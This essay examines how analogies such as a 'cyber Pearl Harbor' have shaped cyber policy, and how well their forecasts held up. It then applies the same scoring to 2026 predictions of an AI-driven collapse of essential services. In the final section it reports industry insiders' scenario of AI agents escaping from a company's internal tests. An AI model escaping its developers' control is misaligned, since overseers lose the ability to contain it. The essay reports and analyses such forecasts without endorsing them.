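# Analogies in Cyber Policy and What Their Record Predicts for AI Governance

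## What cyber policy borrowed and how to score an analogy

Cyber policy covers the laws, strategies, diplomacy and contracts that governments and firms use to deal with attacks on computer systems. Large attacks are few and recent, so for more than thirty years policymakers have reasoned from older dangers and remedies, such as the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, nuclear deterrence, arms control, public health and fire insurance. Similar comparisons are now common in the debate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, finds the comparison with nuclear technology especially widespread.

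Officials have also relied on analogies in larger matters than computer security. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note that US President Lyndon Johnson scribbled to himself while considering a massive intervention in Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed within a year. Johnson took a forecast (Thailand would be next) and a policy (do not give in) from that episode. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson sent the troops.

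### Attacks on computers and the usual comparisons

Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The software's maker can fix the flaw with an update, called a patch, but the patch protects only machines whose owners install it. A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls together and can use to flood a website with so many requests that the site stops working.

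In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a 2017 essay collection on cyber conflict, Perkovich and Levite list several state cyberattacks that fell short of war. Russia attacked Estonia in 2007. Stuxnet, a US-led operation, damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iran attacked the desktop computers of the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The chapter also describes how cyber tools differ from other weapons. They are cheap, and a state that cannot build them can buy them on grey and black markets. Attackers work at a distance and in secret, and a program that copies files can also prepare the way for sabotage. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, takes time, and technical evidence alone rarely settles it. Attackers often cannot predict how far the damage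 will spread or how long a tool will keep working.

Each of the main analogies suggests a policy. Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which date back to 1991, call for preparation against a surprise attack. Strategists borrowed the idea of deterrence from the nuclear age, in which a state threatens retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or makes an attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence*, published by CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that officials who base cyber policy on that comparison are making a potentially dangerous misjudgment. Advocates of arms control want agreed limits on cyber weapons, and must address verification, which means checking that each party keeps the agreement. People who compare computers to patients recommend hygiene and herd immunity, while people who compare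 them to insured buildings want insurers to demand precautions.

### How an analogy works

The standard psychological account of analogy is structure mapping, which Gentner (1983) set out in *Structure-Mapping*. An analogy has a source, the familiar case (Gentner calls it the "base"), and a target, the new one. A person who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system first pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. They then carry over the relations between objects, so REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus), but not attributes of single objects, such as the sun's yellow color. The list of matched features is called the mapping.

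An analogy carries over only some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, which she calls systematicity. The attraction between sun and planet is F = Gm₁m₂/R², and the attraction between nucleus and electron has the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses. In both systems, the lighter body orbits because it accelerates more under the shared force, and temperature plays no part.

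People then infer that the target shares other features of the source that are connected to the matched relations. Gentner (2025) stresses in *Analogy* that such inferences are not guaranteed to be correct. An inference must fit the matched structure and not contradict what people already know about the target, and if they have a goal, it should be relevant to that goal.

Another of Gentner's examples, from 1983, can be used to locate a weak point in policy analogies. To explain how a warm house loses heat, a teacher may compare heat with water in a punctured vessel. The relation in the source has two causes:

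CAUSE {AND [PUNCTURE (vessel), CONTAIN (vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM (water, vessel)}

A policy borrowed from another field worked there because some other condition also held. That precondition is easy to overlook when borrowing the policy, because people remember the measure and its result.

People also tend to retrieve the wrong cases. Gentner (2025) reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave participants a scenario and asked them for a persuasive analogy. Each scenario matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent retrieved and used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. Experts do better within their own field, but cyber policy is new to most senior officials.

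The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found the same weakness in governments. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of Johnson's 1965 decisions on Vietnam that drew on interviews with senior officials, he observed that leaders choose analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities" (quoted in Hornstein, *Afghanistanization*, 2021). Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think, and not merely to justify what they have already chosen. He distinguishes six tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes, suggesting a course of action, estimating its chances, judging whether it is right, and identifying its dangers. Three analogies competed in 1965. Korea favoured gradual escalation, Munich ruled out appeasement, and Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat of 1954, was a warning that carried less weight than the other two.

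Scholars dispute whether the analogies caused the decision. Johnson also feared that voters would punish him for being soft on communism. Gavan Duffy, another political scientist, objected in 2001 that Khong gives individual decision makers too much weight and the structures around them too little. Khong (2002) replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain, but Duffy (2003) was not persuaded. Much the same doubt applies to cyber policy. An official may invoke Pearl Harbor out of conviction or to win a budget, though a public forecast can be checked in either case.

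The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). As Donato (2024) explains in *A Framework for Foresight*, they told officials to start by sorting what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. When someone offers an analogy, the staff list the likenesses and differences, and May thought that fewer than three of each called for more discussion. Neustadt and May also suggested that officials put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds.

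Their model case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President John F. Kennedy and his advisers tested comparisons before relying on them. The group dropped the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as uninstructive. They kept Pearl Harbor, with the United States in Japan's role if it launched a sudden air strike on Cuba, and that comparison persuaded Kennedy against the strike. When Pearl Harbor is used in cyber policy, the United States is nearly always the victim.

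### Experiments on analogies and judgment

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices of the decisions that adversaries made in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgment did little better than novices. High confidence did not indicate accuracy either. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 percent of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 percent of the 35 low-confidence ones.

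Green and Armstrong then tried a more disciplined use of analogies. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes the procedure. An expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each is to the target, and matches each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, not the expert, then turns those answers into a forecast. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong 2007) reports that forecasts for eight conflicts were 46 percent accurate with this procedure. Without it, they were 32 percent accurate, little better than chance. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one reached 60 percent. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

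So analogies improved the forecasts, but more than half were still wrong. The 60 percent figure covers only a select group, who may have known more to begin with. Cyber debates also rarely meet its two conditions, since speakers usually arrive with a single analogy and almost nobody now in office has direct experience of 1941. The experimental conflicts came with a list of possible outcomes, which a general warning about cyber attack does not provide. Forecasters can also use aids other than analogies. INFORMS cites an earlier study in which Green cut forecasting error by 47 percent by having people act out the conflict in assigned roles.

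A different set of experiments tested whether a comparison changes the remedy people choose. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave readers a short report on crime in an invented city. The report described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it. The first group was more likely to propose policing and punishment, and the second was more likely to propose social reform. Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the work in 2014 with extra control conditions and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new data that again showed the effect. This evidence suggests that a metaphor in a short text has a modest influence at most. The experiments did not test what happens when officials repeat a comparison for decades and build institutions around it.

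### Two catalogues of cyber analogies

The US military commissioned its own collection of analogies. The Cyber Analogies Project began in 2012 to help US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, find useful comparisons. The Naval Postgraduate School published the result as *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014), whose intended readers included "very senior, busy, responsible people". Three of its ten chapters concern surprise attack, two draw on air warfare, and others cover advance authority to use nuclear weapons, British economic warfare in 1914 and Silicon Valley.

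In the final chapter the political scientist Robert Axelrod lists 35 analogies, from David and Goliath to the World Trade Organization, each with a lesson. He gives four uses for them: to motivate people by fear or inspiration, to demonstrate what is possible, to supply examples of things to avoid, and to pick out features of the past worth thinking about. He does not include forecasting. One entry draws opposite lessons from two comparisons. The comparison with biodiversity implies that an organisation is harder to knock out if it runs many different systems, while the comparison with a chain implies that the same organisation is only as good at keeping information secret as its weakest link. Both comparisons are sound within limits, and an official who already favours one policy will find an analogy to support it.

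Perkovich and Levite (2017) took up the idea at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*. Conversations with policymakers in seven countries, including Russia and China, had convinced them that officials constantly use historical analogies, "aptly and inaptly". Their book revises four essays from the 2014 report and adds ten new ones, on subjects such as drones, the railways of 1914 and privateers (private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade). They argue that much of what an analogy teaches comes from finding where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* similarly argues that discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

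The editors assembled fourteen analogies, in the most careful project of its kind, but declined to recommend policy to any government. They wrote in the conclusion that the cyber world was changing so fast that prescriptions made out of context would be "suboptimal", and they confined themselves to general principles and objectives. Declining to prescribe policy was consistent with using analogies, because a comparison can clarify a question without answering it. Valeriano's *Reasoning by Analogy in Cyberspace*, written when the book was released, went further, arguing that analogies are excellent for teaching but that this does not make them useful for policy.

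Valeriano's example was a remark at the book's launch that major powers would never give up their new technological tools. But in 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Valeriano adds that they may have been willing because nobody could steer a balloon. His counter-example therefore also depends on a condition, that the weapon was of little use, and anyone who applies it to cyber weapons has to show that they are of little use too.

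### Four questions for scoring an analogy

An analogy in policy usually carries two claims. The event forecast is what its users expect to happen. The policy forecast is their claim that a measure which worked in the source will work in the target. The two can fail separately, since a danger may be real and the borrowed remedy useless, or the danger imaginary and the remedy worth having anyway. Four questions cover the record:

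1. Did the forecast event occur?
2. Did the borrowed measure work?
3. Was its precondition present in the target?
4. What did the analogy draw attention away from?

The question about attention is there because even a comparison that turns out right may have done some harm. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* describes analogies as cutting short the search for information, which makes them attractive when time is short but leads people to overlook differences.

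The military's description of cyberspace as a "domain", alongside land, sea, air and space, is a convenient test case. The word cyberspace came from the novelist William Gibson, who later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". Betz and Stevens (2013) recount in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* that the US Department of Defense was defining cyberspace as a global domain by 2010. By then, air forces were also describing it as a place to "fly, fight, and win". Betz and Stevens see such language as partly a bid for responsibility and money.

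Its event forecast, that armed forces would fight each other for control of this space, has come true only in part. States constantly operate against one another there, and modern armed forces depend on networks for most of what they do. But Perkovich and Levite wrote in 2017 that the major powers had not yet fought each other in escalating warfare in the cyber era, and that cyber weapons were especially useful in the grey zone below armed conflict.

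The borrowed measure was a military organisation for the new domain, with its own forces and doctrine, that aimed for superiority. It worked as a way to organise soldiers, and in 2014 US Cyber Command wanted to expand nearly five-fold from about a thousand people. But it had not given the military control of the domain. Goldman and Arquilla, writing for the command itself, complained that same year that nobody had a shared picture of activity across all networks and that private firms were reluctant to admit break-ins.

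A navy can command a stretch of sea because the sea stays where it is and nobody owns it. Betz and Stevens point out that cyberspace is man-made. Its owners can switch off the hardware and rewrite the software, and every physical part of it belongs to some person, company or country. Brookings' *The Wrong War* counts 5,039 internet service providers among the businesses that own most of the network. An armed force can defend its own part and break into other people's, but it cannot occupy the whole.

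The picture of rival forces in a contested space also drew attention to some enemies more than others. An unnamed participant in the workshops behind the Betz and Stevens article said that states had prepared to defend themselves against other states and had not regarded "hacktivists" (politically motivated hackers) as dangerous. The participant admitted that "in hindsight, that assessment was wrong."

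Betz and Stevens grant that the metaphor is effective for teaching policymakers, and they quote the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that people cannot help experiencing networks as a kind of place. A commander who must protect military networks in wartime can reasonably treat them as territory to defend. The metaphor causes problems when it is extended to the rest of the network, which the military does not own.

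### Why scoring is hard

Hindsight is the most familiar difficulty in scoring an analogy. In 1976 US health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and began a mass vaccination campaign, but the pandemic did not come, as *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause 2006) recounts. The officials had to choose before anyone knew, and a one-in-ten chance of another 1918 might have justified the campaign, even though the comparison is easy to call foolish now. A fair score therefore depends on what people could have known at the time. It helps to find a contemporary who named the decisive difference, as Mansfield tried to do for Johnson.

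Vague claims are harder to score because no outcome can clearly prove them wrong. A warning that a catastrophic attack is a growing possibility has no date, threshold of damage or probability, so its author can count almost any later incident as confirmation. Johnson's note is more specific than most because it names a country. North Vietnam won in 1975 and Thailand did not fall. But Laos and Cambodia did, so a defender of the note could say that Johnson was right about neighbouring countries falling and wrong only about which ones. Scorers have to decide what counts as a hit before they look at the record, and if a claim is too vague for that, they should record "no score".

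Warnings may also prevent what they predict. If officials fear an attack, spend money on defence and then see no attack, the fear may have been groundless or the defence may have worked. The same ambiguity arises with the swine flu campaign, in which vaccination was followed by no pandemic. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs a comparison, such as whether the virus spread among unvaccinated people. For a cyber warning, the comparison is with countries, industries or firms that ignored the advice. If they suffered no more than those that prepared, the warning does not explain the lack of attacks.

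## Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since 1991

On 27 June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security consultant, told a committee of the US Congress that government and business computers were practically defenceless, "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". He added that the privacy of most Americans had virtually disappeared. In *Information Warfare*, Schwartau (1994) repeated the testimony and predicted attacks on personal records, companies and whole economies. Officials took up the Pearl Harbor comparison and paid much less attention to the remark about privacy.

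### From a hearing to a war game

According to Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, at least three other people have some claim to the phrase, and it was common in defence circles by the mid-1990s. Ronald Gove of the contractor SAIC used it at a 1995 conference on information warfare, saying that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience". The remark is in Elon University's collection of predictions about the internet.

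In the same year, the research organisation RAND built a war game for the Pentagon called "The Day After in Cyberspace". *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995, with senior officials and telecommunications executives as players. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia, and information systems begin to fail in the United States and elsewhere. A shorter account, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), adds that the failures seem to come both from foreign attackers and from American groups opposed to intervention. Players therefore had to decide on a military response without being sure who had attacked them.

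The players wanted one office close to the president to take charge, and they wanted a study of which systems were vulnerable. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems that would keep the country running during an attack, modeled on the emergency communications network for nuclear war. They disagreed about how serious the threat was. Molander and colleagues noticed that players nearly always became more worried as the exercise went on, said the same had happened to them, and attributed it to the difficulty of the problems. But the players spent the exercise in a scenario where the attack was already under way, which might itself have worried them, and RAND had no comparison group that studied the same systems without the scenario.

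In its list of the features of information warfare, RAND also expected new techniques of deception and image manipulation to make it harder for a government to win public support for its security policy. Later warnings mostly left this out.

In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the country might one day face "an electronic Pearl Harbor". The task force asked for $3 billion over five years to strengthen military computers and telecommunications (Government Executive, 1997). Meanwhile a presidential commission was studying threats to eight kinds of infrastructure, from electricity to water. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*, former Senator Sam Nunn, who had used the same phrase, said that Defense Department systems were attacked about 250,000 times a year and more than half of the attempts succeeded.

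George Smith examined the 250,000 figure in his 1998 article *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 reports of intrusions in 1995. It assumed that victims reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions, so it divided 500 by 0.002 to get 250,000. The computer scientist who had led the best-known investigation of the period called the result bogus because the underlying reports included users' mistakes and harmless probes. Smith also pointed out that a primary author of the Defense Science Board report was an executive vice president of SAIC, which employed Gove and sold computer security.

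Smith's argument about what attackers could do was weaker. He argued that viruses made poor weapons because a virus's author could not foresee the variety of systems it would encounter, and that a saboteur with an insider's help could just as well smash the server with a hammer. Stuxnet later showed that a state with good intelligence could write code for a single industrial target.

### What officials meant by it

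The best-known user of the phrase is Leon Panetta. At his 2011 confirmation hearing as defence secretary, he spoke of "a strong likelihood that the next Pearl Harbor" could be a cyberattack on power, financial and government systems (quoted in Small Wars Journal). In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech to business executives in New York on 11 October 2012, he described an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life and would paralyse the nation. One of his examples, according to CyberScoop, was hackers derailing trains that carried lethal chemicals. He also invoked 9/11, telling the audience that "this is a pre-9/11 moment" (Atlantic Council, *Panetta on cyber threats to the US*).

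Panetta gave no date. Taken literally, his 2011 sentence describes the form the next Pearl Harbor would take and leaves open whether one would happen. But he was definite about the scale of the harm, so a later observer can at least say whether such an attack has happened.

He was less specific about the attacker. He mentioned "nation states or violent extremist groups", according to Security Magazine, and Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012) reports that officials had China, Russia, Iran and militant groups in mind. The list was longer in 1998, when George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified to the Senate. *Cyber Attack* (1998), a summary of the hearing, lists foreign militaries, terrorists, criminals, business rivals and disgruntled employees.

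Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through US public debate from 1991 to 2016, combining content analysis with a close reading of the rhetoric. They found that its meaning changed little over that period. It referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Government officials did the most to spread the fear, and journalists uncritically repeated their claims, which were often vague about who would attack and often lacked evidence.

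*Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (Conway 2008) argues that US media helped to construct the threat, alternately presenting states and terrorists as the likely attackers. In 2003, for example, the technology journalist Dan Verton imagined al-Qaida, Russian hackers and discontented energy workers jointly attacking the Pacific Northwest. The public was receptive. In a survey of internet users in 19 cities, published in June 2001, 45 percent agreed completely that computer terrorism would be a growing problem and another 35 percent agreed somewhat.

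Straub doubts that the phrase's meaning was so stable. He cites writers who used it to mean complacency, an undefended system, or any shock that makes a society take a weakness seriously. But an official who heard it in a budget hearing would most likely have thought of blackouts and deaths, so that is the meaning to compare with events.

### The comparison and the events

In the popular version of the analogy, a cyberattack would resemble the 1941 attack in four ways: it would come by surprise, a state would carry it out, a single strike would do decisive damage, and the nation would unite and mobilise. Several serious incidents in the decade after Panetta's hearing can be compared with this version.

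| Incident | Attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, December 2015 and December 2016 | Russia | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours in 2015. Part of Kyiv lost it for about an hour in 2016. |
| US presidential election, 2016 | Russia | Hackers stole and leaked emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Russians posed as Americans on social media. |
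| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | A corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software wiped computers around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Russia | Spies used a software update to enter nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminals | A company shut the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for almost a week and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. |

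Most of these incidents surprised their victims. Japan needed secrecy only until its attack on Pearl Harbor began, whereas the SolarWinds intruders wanted to stay hidden after they broke in and did so for months. In Ukraine, only the timing and method were a surprise, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was already fighting in the east of the country.

States carried out four of the five attacks, as the analogy implies, and terrorists carried out none. But the attack that most visibly interrupted American life came from a gang that wanted money. The gang broke into Colonial's business computers, and the company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution.

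The idea of a single decisive blow fared worst. Route Fifty's *Is a 'digital Pearl Harbor' in our future?* (2009) had already explained how computer networks differ from Pearl Harbor. Japan could do so much damage at once because many ships were vulnerable in the same place at the same time, and even then the aircraft carriers escaped. Computer networks are dispersed and varied, so an attacker who finds one flaw cannot exploit every system. The Ukrainian power cuts support this argument. Hackers opened circuit breakers remotely, which showed that such an attack was possible, but crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Ukrainian society did not break down during the outages. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson had used research on past disasters to argue that it is unrealistic to expect infrastructure failure to cause social collapse.

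NotPetya is the best evidence on the other side. It spread worldwide within hours because many companies had not fixed a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its loss at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost more and fought its insurers in court over the claim. So networks can be uniform enough for one piece of code to do enormous harm. However, the harm was financial and was spread across firms in many countries, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Smith had predicted in 1998 that a virus would rebound on its users, but he had also expected this to deter armed forces from using one, and it did not deter Russia's.

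None of these incidents led to anything comparable to Congress's declaration of war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions over Russian interference in that year's election, while Americans argued about whether the interference had mattered. Attackers were also harder to identify than in 1941, when the aircraft carried Japanese markings. Washington and London took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

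Commentators have nonetheless declared several times that a cyber Pearl Harbor had happened. The director of the National Security Agency applied the term to the Sony hack of 2014. Others applied it to the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds federal employees' records, and to the SolarWinds hack. Late in 2020 the lawyer Sidney Powell used it for a nonexistent foreign plot to rig voting machines. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, object that nobody could overlook a real cyber Pearl Harbor. They classify both the OPM theft and SolarWinds as espionage, which states routinely conduct against one another.

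### Harms outside the picture

Schwartau's neglected remark about privacy turned out to be the better forecast. Straub lists breaches of 3 billion records at Yahoo, personal information on 148 million people at the credit bureau Equifax, and 21.5 million background investigation files at OPM. Investigators attributed the OPM breach to the Chinese government. The OPM files describe applicants for security clearances and their relatives and associates, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to find recruits or identify spies. None of these thefts included a day like 7 December 1941. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, tried to adapt the phrase by speaking of "daily digital Pearl Harbors", but daily attacks lack most of what made Pearl Harbor a useful comparison.

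Critics also blame the analogy for distracting the United States from the kind of attack it suffered in 2016. Writing for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, Lawson and Middleton argue that constant worry about doomsday made it harder to see actual threats. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that by concentrating on infrastructure the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. *Investor's Business Daily* had made a more accurate forecast in 2013, when it wrote that the next cyberattack would probably begin with the words "You've got mail". In March 2016 Russian hackers obtained the password of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, with an email disguised as a security alert from Google.

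The charge needs evidence that officials would have acted differently without the analogy, and the record is mixed. James Clapper, the country's most senior intelligence official, had told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the main danger, so not everyone had accepted the analogy. RAND had put the manipulation of public opinion on its list twenty years earlier. The analogy also had little to do with the failure in September 2015, when the FBI called the Democratic National Committee to warn that hackers were in its network and the call went to a technician who doubted that it was genuine.

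When officials responded to Russian interference in the summer and autumn of 2016, they put much of their effort into guarding voting systems. They had some reason to, since Russian hackers had entered Illinois's voter registration database. But the operation that reached the most voters consisted of leaks and social media posts, for which the government had no comparable plan. Officials were better prepared to protect machinery because they had spent years planning for that. The Pearl Harbor analogy probably contributed to this habit, but the evidence does not show that it caused the failure.

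A newer precedent may have had a similar effect four years later. Lawson and Valeriano think officials were so preoccupied with a possible hack of the 2020 election that they missed SolarWinds, but they offer no more direct evidence for this than the critics of 2016 had for their claim.

### Pearl Harbor from the attacker's side

The most serious defenders of the analogy think its popular users have misunderstood 1941. In their introduction to *Cyber Analogies*, Goldman and Arquilla stress that Japan attacked when its relations with the United States were at their lowest point and Washington had already sent warnings. Some of the precautions that followed made things worse. The army commander in Hawaii feared sabotage and had aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. The fleet was only part of Japan's objective. Japan wanted to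 stop American forces from interfering with its other attacks, which began within hours in Malaya, the Philippines, Guam and elsewhere.

According to Straub's summary, the political scientist James Wirtz builds on this reading to forecast that a weaker opponent will combine a cyberattack with conventional operations and present the United States with a fait accompli. The attack will disable, at little cost, forces that took enormous sums to build. Emily Goldman and Michael Warner, both of US Cyber Command, take the attacker's point of view in "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible", their chapter in the collection by Perkovich and Levite. They argue that a limited blow that delays the American response can be a rational choice for a state that would lose a long war.

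This changes the analogy considerably, because the attack no longer has to be decisive, only well timed. The likely targets are the communications, ports and railways that an army depends on to move. The attack comes during a crisis that everyone can see, and the attacker miscalculates by provoking national mobilisation. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Straub also cites, calls the Pearl Harbor raid a "military inconvenience", because most of the damaged equipment was nearly obsolete or soon repaired, while the shock made Americans want to fight. From the attacker's reasoning, Goldman and Arquilla conclude that policy should aim to convince opponents that a cyberattack will not cripple US forces. This strategy, deterrence by denial, requires systems that recover quickly more than it requires warnings to the public.

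On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border into Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attacker, timing and purpose match what Wirtz described, but the effect was smaller than he had feared. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, including Starlink satellite terminals that began to arrive within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

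The relevant case for the United States is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft described publicly in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the continental United States and its territories, including Guam, which has major US military bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, partly because many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying.

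Goldman and Warner deserve credit for describing the logic six years before Microsoft's report provided evidence for it. That evidence is still incomplete, because it shows access rather than an attack, and the agencies inferred the purpose from the choice of targets. Some of the access may also be meant for deterrence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a warning. Japan gave no such hint in 1941, because it would have lost the advantage of surprise. If Beijing wants Washington to know about the access, the intrusions may be more like a threat than a surprise attack such as Pearl Harbor.

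### Laws and money

Officials who use such phrases often want funds or legislation, as CyberScoop notes, and some former Western intelligence officials now wonder whether the language has had its intended effect. In his speech, Panetta urged Congress to pass measures such as the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which had failed in the Senate that August after privacy advocates raised concerns, according to *Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warns of ‘cyber Pearl Harbor’* (2012). Senate votes before and after the speech give a rough measure of its effect. The bill needed 60 votes to advance and got 52 in August and 51 in November, a month after the speech. President Barack Obama instead issued an executive order in February 2013, which led to voluntary security standards for companies.

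Private ownership was an obstacle here too, though the comparison with Pearl Harbor tends to hide this. The US Navy could have moved its own ships or put them on alert in 1941, but the government has to persuade, pay or compel companies to prepare for a cyberattack. Players in RAND's 1995 exercise recognized this and asked for tax incentives and close coordination with industry.

Warnings helped produce money and organisations. The infrastructure commission of the 1990s led to a presidential directive in 1998 that set up new centres for sharing information about threats. A much larger programme began in January 2008, and its reported cost ranges from $18 billion to $50 billion over five years. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had persuaded President George W. Bush with a comparison to 9/11 rather than Pearl Harbor, telling him that a successful cyberattack on one big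 bank could do more economic damage than the hijackers of 2001.

Lawson and Valeriano call the defence act for 2021 the most significant cyber security legislation until then. It provided for searches for intruders in government networks, better coordination between agencies and more money for cyber operations. Congress passed it days before news of the SolarWinds attack broke, so it was not a reaction to that attack. Many of its provisions came from a commission whose report opened with a short story about a Washington wrecked by cyberattacks, so such stories may have had some influence on the members who voted for it.

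Schwartau wrote in 2000 that the electronic Pearl Harbor had thankfully not occurred, and that the debate had "contributed to greater security than I thought possible". American electricity companies have had to meet binding cyber security standards since 2008, whereas pipeline companies had only voluntary guidelines until 2021, when ransomware stopped the Colonial pipeline. One incident is not enough to establish a pattern. The electricity rules come from a 2005 law that Congress passed after the blackout of August 2003, which began with overgrown trees and a software fault in Ohio. The pipeline rules followed within weeks of the Colonial attack. In both industries the government imposed binding requirements after an actual failure, but neither failure was the catastrophe that officials had been describing since the 1990s.

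## Predictions that AI will bring down essential services

Leon Panetta, who gave the "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech in 2012, has added AI to his warning. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), he worries that AI tools will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster and cut off power. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode adapts the phrase in its title, *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026). The companies that build the most capable models have also begun to make similar predictions.

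### The "day after" planning

On 9 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). According to the article, they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they believed it would happen within six to twelve months. It could start with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a person finding a harmful use for an already available model.

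The exercises concern politics more than the repair of damaged systems. The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and that Congress would struggle to do so, partly because the economy now depends on AI investment and partly because many models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The executives think that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe, so much of the work is briefing members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company discusses a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable".

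This event forecast is easier to score than Panetta's 2012 forecast because it has a deadline (October 2027) and a list of services. But it has no probability or threshold of damage, so a banking app that fails for an afternoon could count as the loss of a financial service. The insiders are anonymous, so nobody can check their earlier predictions. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, made a similar forecast under his own name. He said in Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025) that "It's definitely going to come," and questioned only whether it would take three, six or twelve months. Within the year, attackers were using AI to run much of their work, but nobody had shut down a country's banks or power.

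### Lawson's reply

Sean Lawson, who had helped trace the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through 25 years of US debate, responded to the Axios story within a week. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that the AI companies are reusing a worn-out script from cyber policy. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. In Lawson's account, journalists contribute when they treat serious people's worry as evidence of the danger.

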